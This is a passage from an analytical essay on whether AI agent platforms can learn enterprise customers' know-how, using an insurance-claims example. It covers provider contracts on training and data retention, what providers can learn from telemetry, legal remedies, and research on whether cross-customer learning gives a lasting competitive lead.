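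Leakage can also reduce how much know-how a firm produces. Suppose an insurer could develop a better method for sorting claims for $300,000, and the method would be worth $400,000 while rivals lacked it. If leakage would take away 30% of that value, the method would be worth only $280,000 and the insurer would drop the project. Arrow worried about this kind of underinvestment by inventors, and here it is the AI platform's customer who underinvests.

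But agents also make know-how more valuable, because a firm can apply a new method to every claim at once without retraining anybody. If agents multiply a method's value by m and leakage takes away a share s, the firm has more reason to invest than it had before it used agents whenever

m(1 − s) > 1.

With s at 30%, m has to exceed about 1.43. If m is 1.5, the method is worth $420,000 and the project goes ahead. Nadella doesn't estimate either number, so it is unclear whether firms would invest less overall. They would probably shift their investment from methods that would work anywhere to knowledge that is useless to anyone else, like the January exception, because they lose almost nothing if it leaks.

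When a method leaks, rivals gain part of what the insurer loses, and by Arrow's reasoning society benefits from the wider use. The benefit is smaller if only one provider gets the method and charges everyone for it.

The third response is to ask for a lower price. If the knowledge is worth more to the provider than the insurer would lose if it leaked, both gain from a deal that lets the provider learn in exchange for a discount between those two amounts. If the insurer would lose more, both gain from a contract that forbids learning. In either case, an insurer that understands the deal pays one price, in money and perhaps also in knowledge. Nadella's phrase about paying twice applies to a customer that hasn't noticed it is also paying in knowledge or can't bargain over it.

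Many customers probably could not get much of a discount in exchange for their know-how. If ten insurers handle burst pipes in roughly the same way, a provider that has learned from nine of them gains little from the tenth and has little reason to offer it a discount. The tenth insurer also cannot protect the method by refusing to share it.

### Microsoft's interest and the providers' replies

Microsoft sells much of what Nadella recommends. He advises firms to own their evaluation sets, train models in their own closed environments and keep the software that coordinates their agents independent of any one model. The Next Web observes that Microsoft has products for each. Sofi, writing for the economics publication ProMarket, agrees that firms should be able to switch models easily, but notes that the advice would steer investment to Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, which benefits whichever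 model wins. Sofi wants firms to be able to switch clouds just as easily. In a later essay, Nadella argued that most companies don't need the smartest model. Hunt (2026), in *Microsoft's CEO thinks AI's future depends on a single outcome*, found this argument strong, but also convenient for the company that offers Copilot.

Microsoft also gains when OpenAI and Anthropic do well. It has put billions into OpenAI, and Quartz (2026) reports that it committed $5 billion to Anthropic, which in turn pledged to spend $30 billion on Azure. Microsoft's motives don't affect whether corrections carry know-how or whether providers learn from them, but they may help explain why Nadella's warning is mainly about companies that own models. The argument applies equally to Microsoft's own agent platforms, which can hold the same kinds of traces.

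Agreement from other executives adds little evidence. Nadella quotes Alex Karp, chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir, who has accused the labs of extracting their customers' competitive edge. The investor David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, called Karp "exactly right". But Nolan notes that Palantir sells a way for companies to use any model without exposing their know-how, and BetaKit reports that both men have interests in Anthropic's competitors. When customers restrict their own use of a model, that is better evidence of real concern, because they give something up by doing so.

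The model providers have said little in reply beyond describing their policies on training and metadata. According to 鲍's article *Palantir喊出“忍无可忍”的背后* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly answered Karp, and an unnamed person at an AI lab dismissed him as promoting his own interests. Anthropic did not respond when Quartz asked about Nadella's separate criticism of its restrictions on Fable. Customers who believe a provider's policy against training on business data have an answer to the third step of Nadella's argument, but not to his complaint that providers reserve the right to learn from how customers use their models while restricting customers from training their own models on the outputs.

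## Storing a customer's knowledge versus learning from it

Suppose an insurance adjuster cuts an agent's proposed payout from $4,200 to $3,900 and types the reason into the platform. The provider can store that correction in the trace. It can process the correction for the insurer by having the agent read it and redraft the letter. It can use the correction to improve the insurer's own agents, through their memory or a model that only this insurer uses, which is within-customer learning. Or it can use the correction to improve a model, test or product that serves other companies or the provider itself, which is cross-customer learning.

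The insurer pays for storage, processing and the improvement of its own agents. Nadella's argument about giving up know-how in exchange for AI concerns a fourth use, learning across customers. The provider can use one stored copy for all four, so the insurer can't tell how its data is used by knowing where it is stored, and has to rely mostly on the contract.

### What the contracts allow

OpenAI and Anthropic both promise not to train on business customers' content by default, but the promises differ in scope. Under its Services Agreement, OpenAI may use the content only to provide the service, obey the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse, and not "to develop or improve the Services" unless the customer explicitly agrees. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, recorded the same wording in July 2026 in *No Use of Customer Content for Training*. Under the shorter rule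 in Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the company "may not train models on Customer Content from Services".

Suppose a provider turned the insurer's 300 hardest claims into a test for its next model. OpenAI's clause would forbid this, because a test helps to develop the service. Anthropic's rule covers only training, so it would not forbid the test by itself. Anthropic's confidentiality clause probably would, since it lets Anthropic use customer content only to exercise its rights and perform its obligations under the contract. But the customer would have to argue that building a test falls outside those uses.

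OpenAI makes a more explicit promise to the US government. In the version of the agreement that the government approved in April 2026, OpenAI also promises not to train any models on customer content, except for the customer's own benefit, or use it "otherwise for commercial advantage". The standard agreement's short list of permitted uses probably rules out the same things, but a large insurer could still reasonably ask for the government's wording.

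Both companies define customer content as inputs and outputs, which covers the claim file, the draft letter and the typed correction. The contracts protect this text better than they protect facts about the work, because it is less clear whether the definition covers how long the agent took, which tool failed or how often adjusters press "approve".

The other large providers make similar promises. *Going Headless* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) includes Google among the companies whose enterprise terms exclude business inputs and outputs from training by default. Microsoft has the same default for its business AI services, and its data protection addendum also rules out using customer data for market research aimed at new products. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic explicitly rules out that use in its main agreement. Salesforce runs some of its agents on other companies' models, under agreements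 that those companies will not keep the data. An insurer using Salesforce's Agentforce therefore depends partly on a contract it is not a party to.

The table compares the full May 2025 text of OpenAI's agreement with Anthropic's current terms. OpenAI's latest version took effect in January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), so some details may have changed.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
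| Customer's feedback about the service | OpenAI may use it freely, without paying | Anthropic may use it, without obligation |
| Customer's use of outputs or the service | No AI models that compete with OpenAI's products, with two exceptions | No competing product or service, including competing AI models |
| Deletion when the contract ends | Within 30 days, unless the law requires otherwise or the content was abusive | On request, except for backups and legal duties |
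| Limit on damages | 12 months' fees, with no limit for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | 12 months' fees, with an exception only for indemnities |
| Notice of changed terms | At least 30 days if OpenAI judges the change material | 30 days, and changes are not retroactive |

The restriction on competing models could affect an insurer that wants to depend less on its provider by training its own small model on its 50,000 traces. OpenAI makes exceptions for models that only classify or organise data, if the insurer does not share them with others, and for models customised through OpenAI's own services. An in-house model that sorts claims by urgency would therefore be allowed. A model that drafts settlement letters would do work the insurer used to buy from OpenAI, and it is unclear whether that counts as competing.

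The adjusters' corrections are inputs, so OpenAI's restriction on outputs doesn't apply to them, but a correction is of little use without the draft it corrects. So neither side can freely train on the complete record of drafts and corrections, which is probably worth more than either part alone.

### How long providers keep the content

Data retention varies by product. ConductAtlas quotes OpenAI's commitment to remove the inputs and outputs of its developer interface (API) after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. In ChatGPT's business plans, OpenAI keeps chats until users delete them, but Enterprise workspace owners can set a limit of 90 days or more.

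Anthropic's promises on data retention changed during 2026. It launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with the 30-day retention rule that kept Fable out of Microsoft's coding assistant. According to a passage quoted in a forum thread by lebovic, *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, Anthropic said it would not train new Claude models on the retained data or use it for anything unrelated to safety. OpenAI then previewed a system for spotting misuse across many requests without keeping their content. OpenAI receives only a signal about the type of risky activity, according to Willing (2026), *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data*.

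Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement after customers objected, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. But Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, as they stood in November, still allow it to keep and review content from any model it designates, even for customers it has promised zero retention. Customers may therefore have better protection in practice than their contract guarantees.

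Short retention reduces the amount of data that a thief could steal or a court could order the platform to hand over. It does much less to prevent the platform from learning from that data, because 30 days is ample time to train on a trace.

### Ways in which customers give the protection up

OpenAI gives some customers free tokens in exchange for sharing their data. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* explains that an organisation's owner can switch on sharing for all projects or some of them. Eligible organisations then get up to a million free tokens (words or pieces of words) a day on larger models, or up to ten million on smaller ones. OpenAI uses the shared data to find usage patterns, measure quality and inform future tests and training.

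The offer of free tokens is close to the bargain in which a customer lets the provider learn in exchange for a discount, but it is not aimed at a large insurer. Enterprise customers can't share their inputs and outputs this way, and the free tokens don't cover agents' tool use.

A separate setting covers evaluation sets. OpenAI runs shared evaluations free, up to seven times a week. It asks customers not to include confidential or proprietary information, but an insurer's grading rules seem bound to be one or the other. An evaluation set may be a firm's most compact statement of what it considers good work, so seven free runs seem to be worth much less than what the firm shares.

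A customer joins Anthropic's Development Partner Program by turning on a single setting, and Anthropic may then train models on what the customer submits. An insurer that cares about its know-how should check who in the company can change such settings.

Employees can also bypass the business contract without meaning to. Anthropic applies its consumer terms to someone using Claude Code, its coding agent, through a personal Pro or Max plan, and its commercial terms to someone using it through a company's Enterprise plan. Under the consumer terms quoted by ConductAtlas, Anthropic may train on a user's material unless the user opts out. Even if the user opts out, it trains on material that the user gives feedback about or that its safety systems flag. OpenAI has a separate setting for training on the full environments of its coding agent, Codex, so a user who opts out in ChatGPT has not necessarily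 opted out of that setting.

An adjuster who pastes a difficult claim into a personal account has therefore moved it under weaker rules. Hydari and Muzaffar list this kind of unsupervised use among the places where learning from customers' content can still happen. In firms that don't control such use, it may well leak more than any breach of an enterprise contract would.

### How a trace becomes a better model

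If a customer does allow training, the provider can use a trace in several ways. In supervised training, the model sees an input, such as a claim file, and the output that an expert finally approved. The training process adjusts the model's weights to make that output more likely. If x is the claim file and y is the approved letter, made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the process minimises

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

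which is a measure of how surprised the model is by each token of the letter. The supplier of the call-centre tool did something like this with past chats. An adjuster's correction adds a comparison, because it pairs a draft that an expert rejected with a version the expert preferred.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a correct answer. The model tries something, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. A person's approval or rejection can supply the score. Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, published an unusually clear example in September 2025. Its Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts or ignores. Suppose the model earns 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, loses 0.25 for a rejected one and gets nothing for staying silent. If p is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion earns on average

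0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%, and nobody has to write down what a good edit looks like. In cycles of about two hours, Cursor released a new version, collected users' responses and trained on them. The feature handled more than 400 million requests a day. The improved model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

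Cursor's result is good evidence that ordinary use can improve a product quickly, but weaker evidence that the same would happen in insurance. An insurer with 200 claims a day produces far fewer responses, and an approval is a less reliable sign of quality when the adjuster has stopped reading closely. A wrong payout may also go unnoticed for months, until the customer complains.

The provider can also extract skills without changing any weights, by having a model read many traces and write the rules it finds in a file. Anthropic's dreaming feature does this for a single customer's agents. If a provider did the same across several insurers, it would get a readable manual of how the industry handles claims. Writing rules in a file costs less than training and works from fewer examples. It also leaves clearer evidence, because a lawyer could read the file.

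### What a provider can learn without training on content

Each of these methods needs the content, so a provider that keeps its promises cannot use them on most business customers. It can still learn from running the service. Hydari and Muzaffar argue that a company whose agents coordinate the work can see which tools the agents call, where tasks fail, which outputs people accept or revise, and which functions people repeatedly request. They do not measure this, but a simple calculation suggests that counts alone could be useful. Suppose a provider runs two versions of an agent on the insurer's 50,000 yearly claims, half on each. If adjusters approve 80% of one version's drafts and 81% of the other's, the gap is almost three times the standard error, so it is probably real. The provider could pick the better version without keeping any claims, though it would not know why that version was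 better.

OpenAI can learn more from automated classifiers, which it may run on business data partly to understand how customers use its services. An OpenAI clause reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Automated Content Classification of Business Data* describes the results as metadata that contains none of the business data itself. How much this metadata reveals depends on how specific the categories are. The label "insurance" is harmless, but "water damage, payout reduced, missing plumber's report" would reveal some of the insurer's practice even though it copies no text. The clause sets no limit on how detailed the labels can be.

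Anthropic has published more about its aggregate analysis than most companies have. Its Clio system, described in 2024, uses a model to summarise each conversation, group similar summaries and describe each group. It drops groups that are too small, so that analysts see patterns instead of individual conversations. In September 2025 Anthropic released a study of about a million transcripts from its API, whose users are mostly businesses and developers. Anthropic found that 77% of this use was automation, in which the customer hands over a whole task.

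So a provider can study business content at scale without training on it. Anthropic's commercial terms don't clearly allow or forbid such research, and much depends on whether it counts as part of providing the service. The method protects details peculiar to one firm well. For example, it would drop the January exception in one mountain district along with the other small groups. But it does not hide what most insurers have in common, which is arguably what a provider would most want to know before building a product for the industry.

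OpenAI places engineers with customers who adopt Frontier and presents them as a direct connection to its research staff. It says it learns from each deployment how its models "need to evolve" to be more useful for the customer's work, and calls this a feedback loop that helps both sides. The account comes from a product announcement and gives no example of a model that changed as a result, but it does establish that OpenAI has this channel to its researchers and means to use it.

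It is hard to define what the engineers may pass on. Suppose an engineer spends three months at the insurer and notices that agents misread invoices with two tax rates. She can report this without revealing anything about a claim. If the insurer's staff complain to her about it, their complaint is feedback, which OpenAI may use "without restriction or compensation". If they explain why they waive the plumber's report in January, that is confidential information and she may not pass it on. In practice she hears both in the same meeting and remembers both. Consultants have always had this problem, but few of them report to a laboratory that can build what they learned into a product for everyone.

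A provider can also turn what it has noticed into tests. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, measures models on tasks that experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote based on their own work, so OpenAI needed no customer content. A provider that sees its agents failing on contractors' invoices could likewise pay a dozen retired adjusters to write invoice tasks, then train its next model until it passes them. Both companies' confidentiality clauses exempt information that a company develops independently, without using the other side's secrets. An insurer could object that the failures were its confidential information, but it would struggle to prove that they led to the tests.

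Of these routes, combining telemetry with paid experts is probably the most valuable to a provider. The telemetry shows where the models are weak and where demand is high, and the experts then lawfully supply the knowledge the models need. This route works much better for general expertise than for any one firm's secrets, since a retired adjuster from another company does not know about the January exception.

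### Whether a customer could detect a breach

Outsiders would find it hard to detect a provider that trained on protected content. An insurer could plant a false rule in its instructions, for example that claims from an invented town need two photographs of the boiler, and then ask each new model about that town. An answer that included the rule would be strong evidence of a breach, but its absence would prove little, because models often fail to memorise text that appears only a few times in their training data. The test also would not detect learning from approval rates or categories. Hydari and Muzaffar make the more general point that outsiders can hardly verify whether a provider is only observing how customers work or also learning from it.

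Audits are of limited help. OpenAI gives customers independent audit reports on request, but these concern its security controls. Its data processing addendum (OpenAI, 2025) also allows a customer to carry out an inspection where data protection law requires it, at most once a year and at the customer's expense. Because the addendum covers only personal data, the insurer could ask what happened to its policyholders' names but not to its rule about plumbers' reports.

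Providers usually treat the make-up of their training data as their own secret. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that secrecy claims can shield self-serving conduct and that courts and regulators should not take them at face value. They think regulators can ordinarily require companies to disclose the characteristics of their training data without harming innovation, especially if only certain audiences see the details. They write about systems that make decisions about people, such as loan applicants, but the idea carries over fairly well to agent platforms. An independent inspector could examine the sources of a training run and tell customers only whether their content was among them.

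Providers seem unlikely to train on protected content deliberately and at large scale, because a large training run involves many employees who could report the breach, and a provider caught doing so would risk much of its enterprise business. Smaller breaches, such as a misconfigured setting or a researcher who uses a few hundred traces for a test, are more plausible and harder to notice.

### Trade secrets and broken promises

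An insurer that did find evidence could sue for breach of contract, but the limits in the table would affect how much it could recover. If it paid $2 million a year and put its loss at $10 million, mostly lost profits, Anthropic's terms would exclude the lost profits and cap the rest at $2 million. OpenAI's May 2025 terms allow claims for lost profits after a breach of confidentiality, and the cap does not apply to wilful misconduct, so deliberate secret training could cost OpenAI the full $10 million. California law, which governs both contracts for US customers, generally stops a company from excusing itself from its own fraud or wilful harm, so Anthropic's limits might not protect it in that case either. Both contracts also send most disputes to private arbitration, one customer at a time, so other insurers might never hear that one of them had won.

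The insurer could bring a separate claim under trade secret law. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, it would have to show that its information qualifies as a trade secret and that someone acquired, disclosed or used it improperly. Sharing a secret with a supplier that has a duty of confidentiality normally preserves it, but the US Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that disclosure to people with no such duty ends the protection. So an insurer whose adjusters paste claims into consumer accounts, or whose administrator switches on data sharing, may struggle to show that it took reasonable steps to keep the information secret.

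The claim is hard to apply to agent platforms. A court will expect the insurer to say precisely what the secret is, which is difficult if it exists only as behavior an agent learned from corrections. The law also allows independent discovery. If next year's model treats plumbers' reports as often pointless during a hard freeze, the provider can say this came from public text or from experts it hired. A lawsuit could force the provider to open its training records, but the insurer needs some evidence before it gets that far.

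The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can act where a single customer can't. In January 2024 its staff warned companies that host AI models for others to keep their privacy and confidentiality commitments, including promises not to train on customers' data, no matter where they made them. The warning expressly covered promises to business customers. A month later the staff added that a company that quietly changes its terms to allow new uses of data may be acting unfairly or deceptively.

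The agency has enforced this principle, though mainly for consumers. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had misled users about face recognition and trained its algorithms on their photos. Everalbum had to delete the models as well as the data. In 2023 Ring, Amazon's home camera company, agreed to pay $5.8 million after the agency accused it of letting staff watch customers' private videos and of using the videos to train algorithms without consent. Ring also had to delete work derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully.

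A large provider would fear an order to delete a model far more than an order to refund a year's fees. But Everalbum was a small company with a face recognition system. A leading language model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and it serves a great many unrelated customers. The FTC would probably hesitate to order its deletion over one insurer's traces, and would more likely settle for a fine, outside monitoring and a promise to keep such data out of the next model.

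## Whether knowledge from many customers gives a lasting lead

A provider may be allowed to learn from its customers' work, either because they agreed to it or because their contracts don't cover what it learns. If it serves a thousand insurers, it sees far more burst-pipe claims than any one insurer or smaller provider. That gives it a lasting lead only if the extra cases keep improving its agents and rivals cannot learn the same things another way.

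### Learning from one customer and from many

Hagiu and Wright's *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (2020) models an incumbent and an entrant that both improve their products by learning from customers' data. In its examples, Google Maps learns across customers by using all its drivers' movements to predict traffic, while a Nest thermostat learns from a single customer by picking up the household's preferred temperatures.

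In the model, a product is worth s + f(N) to a customer, where s is its value without any learning and f(N) is the value that learning adds. With cross-customer learning, N is the number of customers the firm has served so far. With within-customer learning, N is the number of times it has served this particular customer. The two firms compete on price in every period, and the entrant (E) beats the incumbent (I) if

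s_E − s_I ≥ (1 − δ) Σ δʲ [f_I(N_I + j) − f_E(N_E + j)].

The sum runs over periods j = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and δ is the weight people give to the next period compared with this one. The right-hand side is a weighted average of the incumbent's current and future lead in learning, with each firm's learning calculated as if that firm won every period from now on.

For example, suppose the incumbent's learning is worth $150,000 a year to an insurer and cannot improve further. The entrant has learned nothing yet, but if it won the market, its learning would be worth $50,000 more each year until it reached $200,000. With δ at 0.9, the entrant's weighted average is about $155,000, so it wins even if the products are otherwise equal. It would have to charge very little at first and earn the money back later. A lead in data is therefore weak protection against a rival that can eventually learn more,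 perhaps because it has a better model.

The same condition determines who wins under both kinds of learning, but within-customer learning protects a provider only at its existing customers, because every provider starts from zero with a new one. A provider that has run agents at 500 insurers for years would be hard for any of them to leave, but it would have no advantage in competing for the 501st. With cross-customer learning, it can use what it learned from the 500 when competing for each new customer, so only cross-customer learning can give it an advantage across an industry.

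Learning across customers is also more profitable for the winner than learning from each customer separately. An insurer that expects to become dependent on a provider will ask for a lower price before it signs. It has little reason to ask for a discount over what the provider learns from thousands of other customers, because its own choice has almost no effect on that learning. The difference in profit disappears if customers don't look ahead. With either kind of learning, customers get little of the benefit from the leader's later improvement, because the leader can charge for everything it offers beyond the rival's best offer. Hagiu and Wright expect customers to keep some of the gain in a less extreme model of competition.

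Hagiu and Wright argue in *Is knowledge power?* that a provider is hardest to dislodge when it learns both across customers, which helps it win new ones, and within each customer, which helps it keep the ones it has. An insurer then has a reason to choose the provider it expects other insurers to choose, because that provider will improve fastest and switching later will be hard. In a companion article, *Data-enabled learning*, they judge that these network effects are usually weaker than standard ones, such as those of a telephone network.

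### A learning curve for insurance claims

The strength of the lead depends on the shape of f, the learning curve. Nobody has published a curve for agents that handle claims, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Let n be the number of insurers from which a provider has learned, and let the share of claims that its agents get wrong be

2% + 8% × n^(−0.3).

The 2% is made up of errors that no amount of customer data would remove. Learning can reduce the other 8%, and the exponent sets how quickly. Each tenfold increase in customers halves this reducible part, so the total error rate falls from 10% with one insurer to 6.0% with 10, 4.0% with 100 and 3.0% with 1,000.

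For an insurer with 50,000 claims a year, the provider with 1,000 customers makes about 500 fewer errors than the one with 100. If an error costs $300 to fix, the lead is worth $150,000 a year. The smaller provider could still win the insurer's business by charging that much less.

| Exponent | Error with 10 insurers | With 100 | With 1,000 | Insurers a rival needs to come within half a point of the provider with 1,000 |
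| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 (slow learning) | 8.4% | 7.0% | 6.0% | about 310 |
| 0.3 | 6.0% | 4.0% | 3.0% | about 260 |
| 0.6 (fast learning) | 4.0% | 2.5% | 2.1% | about 70 |

Fast learning produces better agents but a weaker lead, because a rival needs few customers to catch up. Hagiu and Wright give the example of smart thermostats, which learn a household's preferences quickly. This helps explain why Nest now faces serious competition. Tong and Manea reach a similar result in *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (2026), which models machines that improve with use, such as warehouse robots. A firm that shares its data with a competitor gives up a large and durable advantage if the learning curve stays steep, but only a small one if the curve levels off early.

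If both providers have the same floor, it doesn't affect the lead. But a rival with a better model might have a floor of 1%, and would then reach 3.0% with only 100 customers. In this example, lowering the floor by one percentage point has the same effect as having ten times as many customers.

A small lead in accuracy can still decide who gets the work. If an insurer lets agents pay claims without human review only when their error rate is below 3.5%, a provider at 4.0% does not qualify. Hagiu and Wright make this point about driver-assistance systems, where the last percentage point of accuracy requires by far the most driving data and is very valuable because lives depend on it.

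Knowledge also goes stale as repair prices, laws and software change. Suppose two providers each work for 100 insurers a year, but the incumbent started ten years earlier. Let n now count years of work for one insurer, so the incumbent has 1,000 when the entrant starts with none. If nothing goes stale, the incumbent still leads by half a point after the entrant's third year. If half of each provider's knowledge becomes useless every year, the incumbent never has more than the equivalent of 200 years of work, and its lead after three years is less than a tenth of a point.

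Knowledge going stale does not help a provider that stays small, though. If the incumbent works for 1,000 insurers a year and the entrant for 100, the incumbent remains about 0.8 points ahead indefinitely, because it collects fresh knowledge ten times as fast. This fits the view in *Layered Data Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) that market power increasingly comes from shaping how future data is generated and who can access it, more than from accumulating datasets.

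The lead is even smaller if the rivals are also large. If 1,000 insurers chose providers in the same proportions as the respondents to VentureBeat's August survey, OpenAI would have about 330, Google 240 and Anthropic 110. On the original curve, their error rates would be 3.4%, 3.5% and 4.0%, compared with 6.0% for a newcomer with 10 insurers. Cross-customer learning would therefore protect established providers much better from newcomers than from each other.

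### Returns to data at Amazon and Bing

Real learning curves differ a lot, and some are nearly flat. In *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019) used Amazon's retail data to examine how its sales forecasts improve. Theory predicts that forecast errors shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so a firm needs four times as much data to halve them. Amazon's forecasts improved as a product's sales history grew longer, but having more products made essentially no difference.

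In Amazon's forecasts, a product's own history resembles within-customer learning, and the histories of other products resemble cross-customer learning. On this evidence, cross-customer learning can add almost nothing. But sales forecasting is a narrow task, and toaster sales may be of little use in predicting tent sales. A good way to check a plumber's invoice probably works at most insurers, so agents should gain more from other customers than Amazon's forecasts gained from other products.

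Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, asked why Google has about 90% of web search and whether its data is the reason. They used Microsoft's records to follow 43,991 search terms that were new to its search engine, Bing, and measured how often users clicked the top result as searches for each term accumulated. Because the people who search for a term change over time, especially if it concerns a news event, they counted only the changes in clicks that came from Bing putting a different result at the top.

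The returns from additional searches were roughly logarithmic, so each doubling added about the same amount. Allcott and colleagues estimated that Google's data would raise Bing's click rate from 23.5% to 24.8%.

Allcott and colleagues ran an experiment with 2,354 people to find out what keeps users with Google. Of the Google users offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58% accepted, and a third of those kept Bing when they were later free to choose. The researchers then used the results to simulate different policies for desktop search in the United States. Giving Bing all of Google's data on searches and clicks left Google's simulated share unchanged at 88.9%. Making every user attentive, well informed and able to switch without effort reduced it to about 76%. Google's position therefore seems to depend more on people who have never tried the alternative than on its data. The researchers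 call their estimate of the value of data more speculative than their other results because it needs strong assumptions.

The study is less informative about newcomers, because Bing already has an enormous amount of data. For a single search term, going from one search to 5,000 raised the click rate by about six percentage points, so early data mattered a good deal. More than a third of Bing's searches were for terms that came up fewer than 100 times in a year. An agent platform with ten insurers would likewise have few examples of most kinds of claim, and even a large platform would have few examples of the rarest kinds.

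Diminishing returns and the value of rare cases probably carry over from search engines to agents. Inattention should matter less, because an insurer can try several providers on its own evaluation set before it signs, while few people test search engines. Agents can also learn from richer data, since an adjuster who corrects a draft and gives the reason can teach an agent a whole rule, while a click shows only which result somebody preferred. Agents' learning curves may therefore be steeper at the start than Bing's and flatten sooner.

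### What one agent can learn from another's work

Learning across customers requires that lessons from one set of tasks help with another, and recent research on agents tests whether they do. These studies use benchmark tasks, not pooled records from real competing firms, so they show more about what is technically possible than about what a provider would gain.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) describes methods for extracting skills from traces. One of them, Agent Workflow Memory, produces workflows that each have a trigger, a series of steps and blanks to fill in for the case at hand. In *Trace2Skill* (2026), researchers distilled skills from one collection of traces and tested them on separate tasks. The skills raised an agent's success rate from 76.9% to 85.3% on PDF documents and from 72.5% to 88.8% on PowerPoint presentations.

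A bigger collection of skills is not always better. *EconSkills* (2026) tested web agents on 360 tasks that used live economic data. Without skills, the agent succeeded on 28.1% of the tasks. With a library of 50 skills loaded all at once, it succeeded on only 11.4%, because the irrelevant skills interfered. When software selected a few skills for each task, the success rate was 28.3%, about the same as with none. On the 150 tasks that resembled those the skills came from, selected skills raised the success rate from 44.0% to 48.0%, but the agent did slightly worse on the rest. A provider with skills from 1,000 insurers would need software that chooses well among them, and a rival with no customers could build equally good selection software.

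Skills also need maintenance. In *SkillShift-Bench*, Chen, Zhou and Li (2026) had agents learn skills on three web systems, then changed the systems' version or visual theme. One method's success rate fell from 53.7% to 41.8%, and to 15.8% when the researchers added pop-up windows that blocked the page. Some of the drop with pop-ups reflects a harder task, because they also hinder an agent with no skills. The models date from 2025, and newer ones probably cope better. Improving how the agent chose its next action, without changing its skills, raised average success from 37.9% to 41.3%. Better judgment can therefore make up for some outdated knowledge, but only a small part in this test.

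### Where rivals could get the same knowledge

Even useful knowledge gives no lead if others can easily get it, and much general know-how is public. In *Resource2Skill*, Fan, Di and colleagues (2026) built skills from tutorial videos, code, articles and finished examples, without any customer's traces. Across seven kinds of work, including spreadsheets, slides and 3D design, the skills raised agents' average scores from 45.0% to 56.8%. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard coding agents achieved nearly half of that gain without the skills, scoring about 50% on the same tasks.

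The gains levelled off at around 200 skills. Expanding the library from 400 skills to its full size added at most 0.8 points in any field. On tasks that the library did not cover, an agent that could search online for new material and turn it into skills improved from 41.2% to 62.8%. A rival could therefore get much of the benefit of a large library from a modest one and fill some of the gaps as they appeared. However, gaps in knowledge such as how an insurer settles a disputed claim may be harder to fill, because people publish very few tutorials about it, compared with many about spreadsheets.

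For less public work, a rival can hire experts. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, give the example of CoCounsel, an AI legal assistant. A team of lawyers, other specialists and engineers spent six months refining about 30,000 legal questions to train it. Hiring 20 retired insurance adjusters for 1,000 hours each at $60 an hour would cost $1.2 million, which is little for a company that trains its own models. The company would gain their general expertise, but not habits that the adjusters had never noticed.

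A rival can also buy records of work. VAAK, a Japanese start-up, acquired 100,000 hours of shop surveillance footage to train software that spots shoplifters. Hagiu and Wright doubt that the footage protects VAAK from competition, because other start-ups can get similar footage. The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* argues that developers of generative AI can buy data or use open sources, so access to data does not currently keep new companies out. This argument is more convincing for general training data than for claim decisions with the adjusters' reasons attached, because an insurer that sold those would be selling its own methods and its customers' private information.

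Old archives may also lack what an agent needs. The start-up x.ai sold an agent that arranged meetings by email. Its founder said that Google, despite all its calendars and messages, had no relevant data, because none of it showed how people respond to an agent that negotiates with them. Likewise, an insurer's archive from before it used agents contains no corrections to an agent's drafts. Companies that already run agents have a head start, but there are several of them, and each collects its own corrections.

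Finally, rivals can imitate what they can see. If one provider's agents start asking for a moisture reading before they approve a new floor, any insurer that uses them will notice and can ask another provider for the same. Hagiu and Wright point out that improvements deep inside a complex process are much harder to copy. For example, an insurer can see that an agent passed a claim to a particular adjuster without seeing the pattern behind that decision.

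### Whether better models make the know-how obsolete

A capable enough model might not need to learn procedures from anyone, because it could work out a sensible checklist for a burst pipe from the policy, the building rules and current repair prices. If better models reduced the learnable part of the error in the claims example from 8% to 2%, the provider with 1,000 insurers would lead the one with 100 by only a quarter of a percentage point.

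Hagiu and Wright offer speech recognition as a precedent. Users had to train early programs, such as Nuance's Dragon, to their own voices, and the programs became more accurate the longer the same person used them. Later systems were trained on existing databases and could understand a new speaker with little or no practice. Many companies then began to sell automatic transcription and telephone services.

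In speech recognition, learning from each customer separately became obsolete, but the newer systems still learned from a great many speakers. No company gained a lasting lead from this because the databases and methods were widely available. If the equivalent records for insurance claims stayed with a few providers, general models could improve in the same way without making those providers any easier to challenge.

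Better models can also make know-how more valuable. In Hagiu and Wright's theory, an improvement that adds the same amount to both firms' products leaves the lead unchanged, while one that gets more value out of each piece of data can enlarge it. Stronger models made better use of the skills that Fan and colleagues built from public material, which added 8.1 points for the weakest of four OpenAI models, 10.5 and 15.0 for the next two, and 13.9 for the strongest. These models came from one company and roughly one period, so the results cannot show whether a much more capable model would still need such help.

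The usual reply to the obsolescence argument is that no model, however capable, can infer private facts. Qian and colleagues say that general models fall short in fields such as healthcare and law mainly because the relevant data is confidential. A strong model might guess that plumbers are busy during a hard freeze, but somebody would have to tell it that a particular insurer waives plumbers' reports in one district, or which manager may approve a payment above $20,000.

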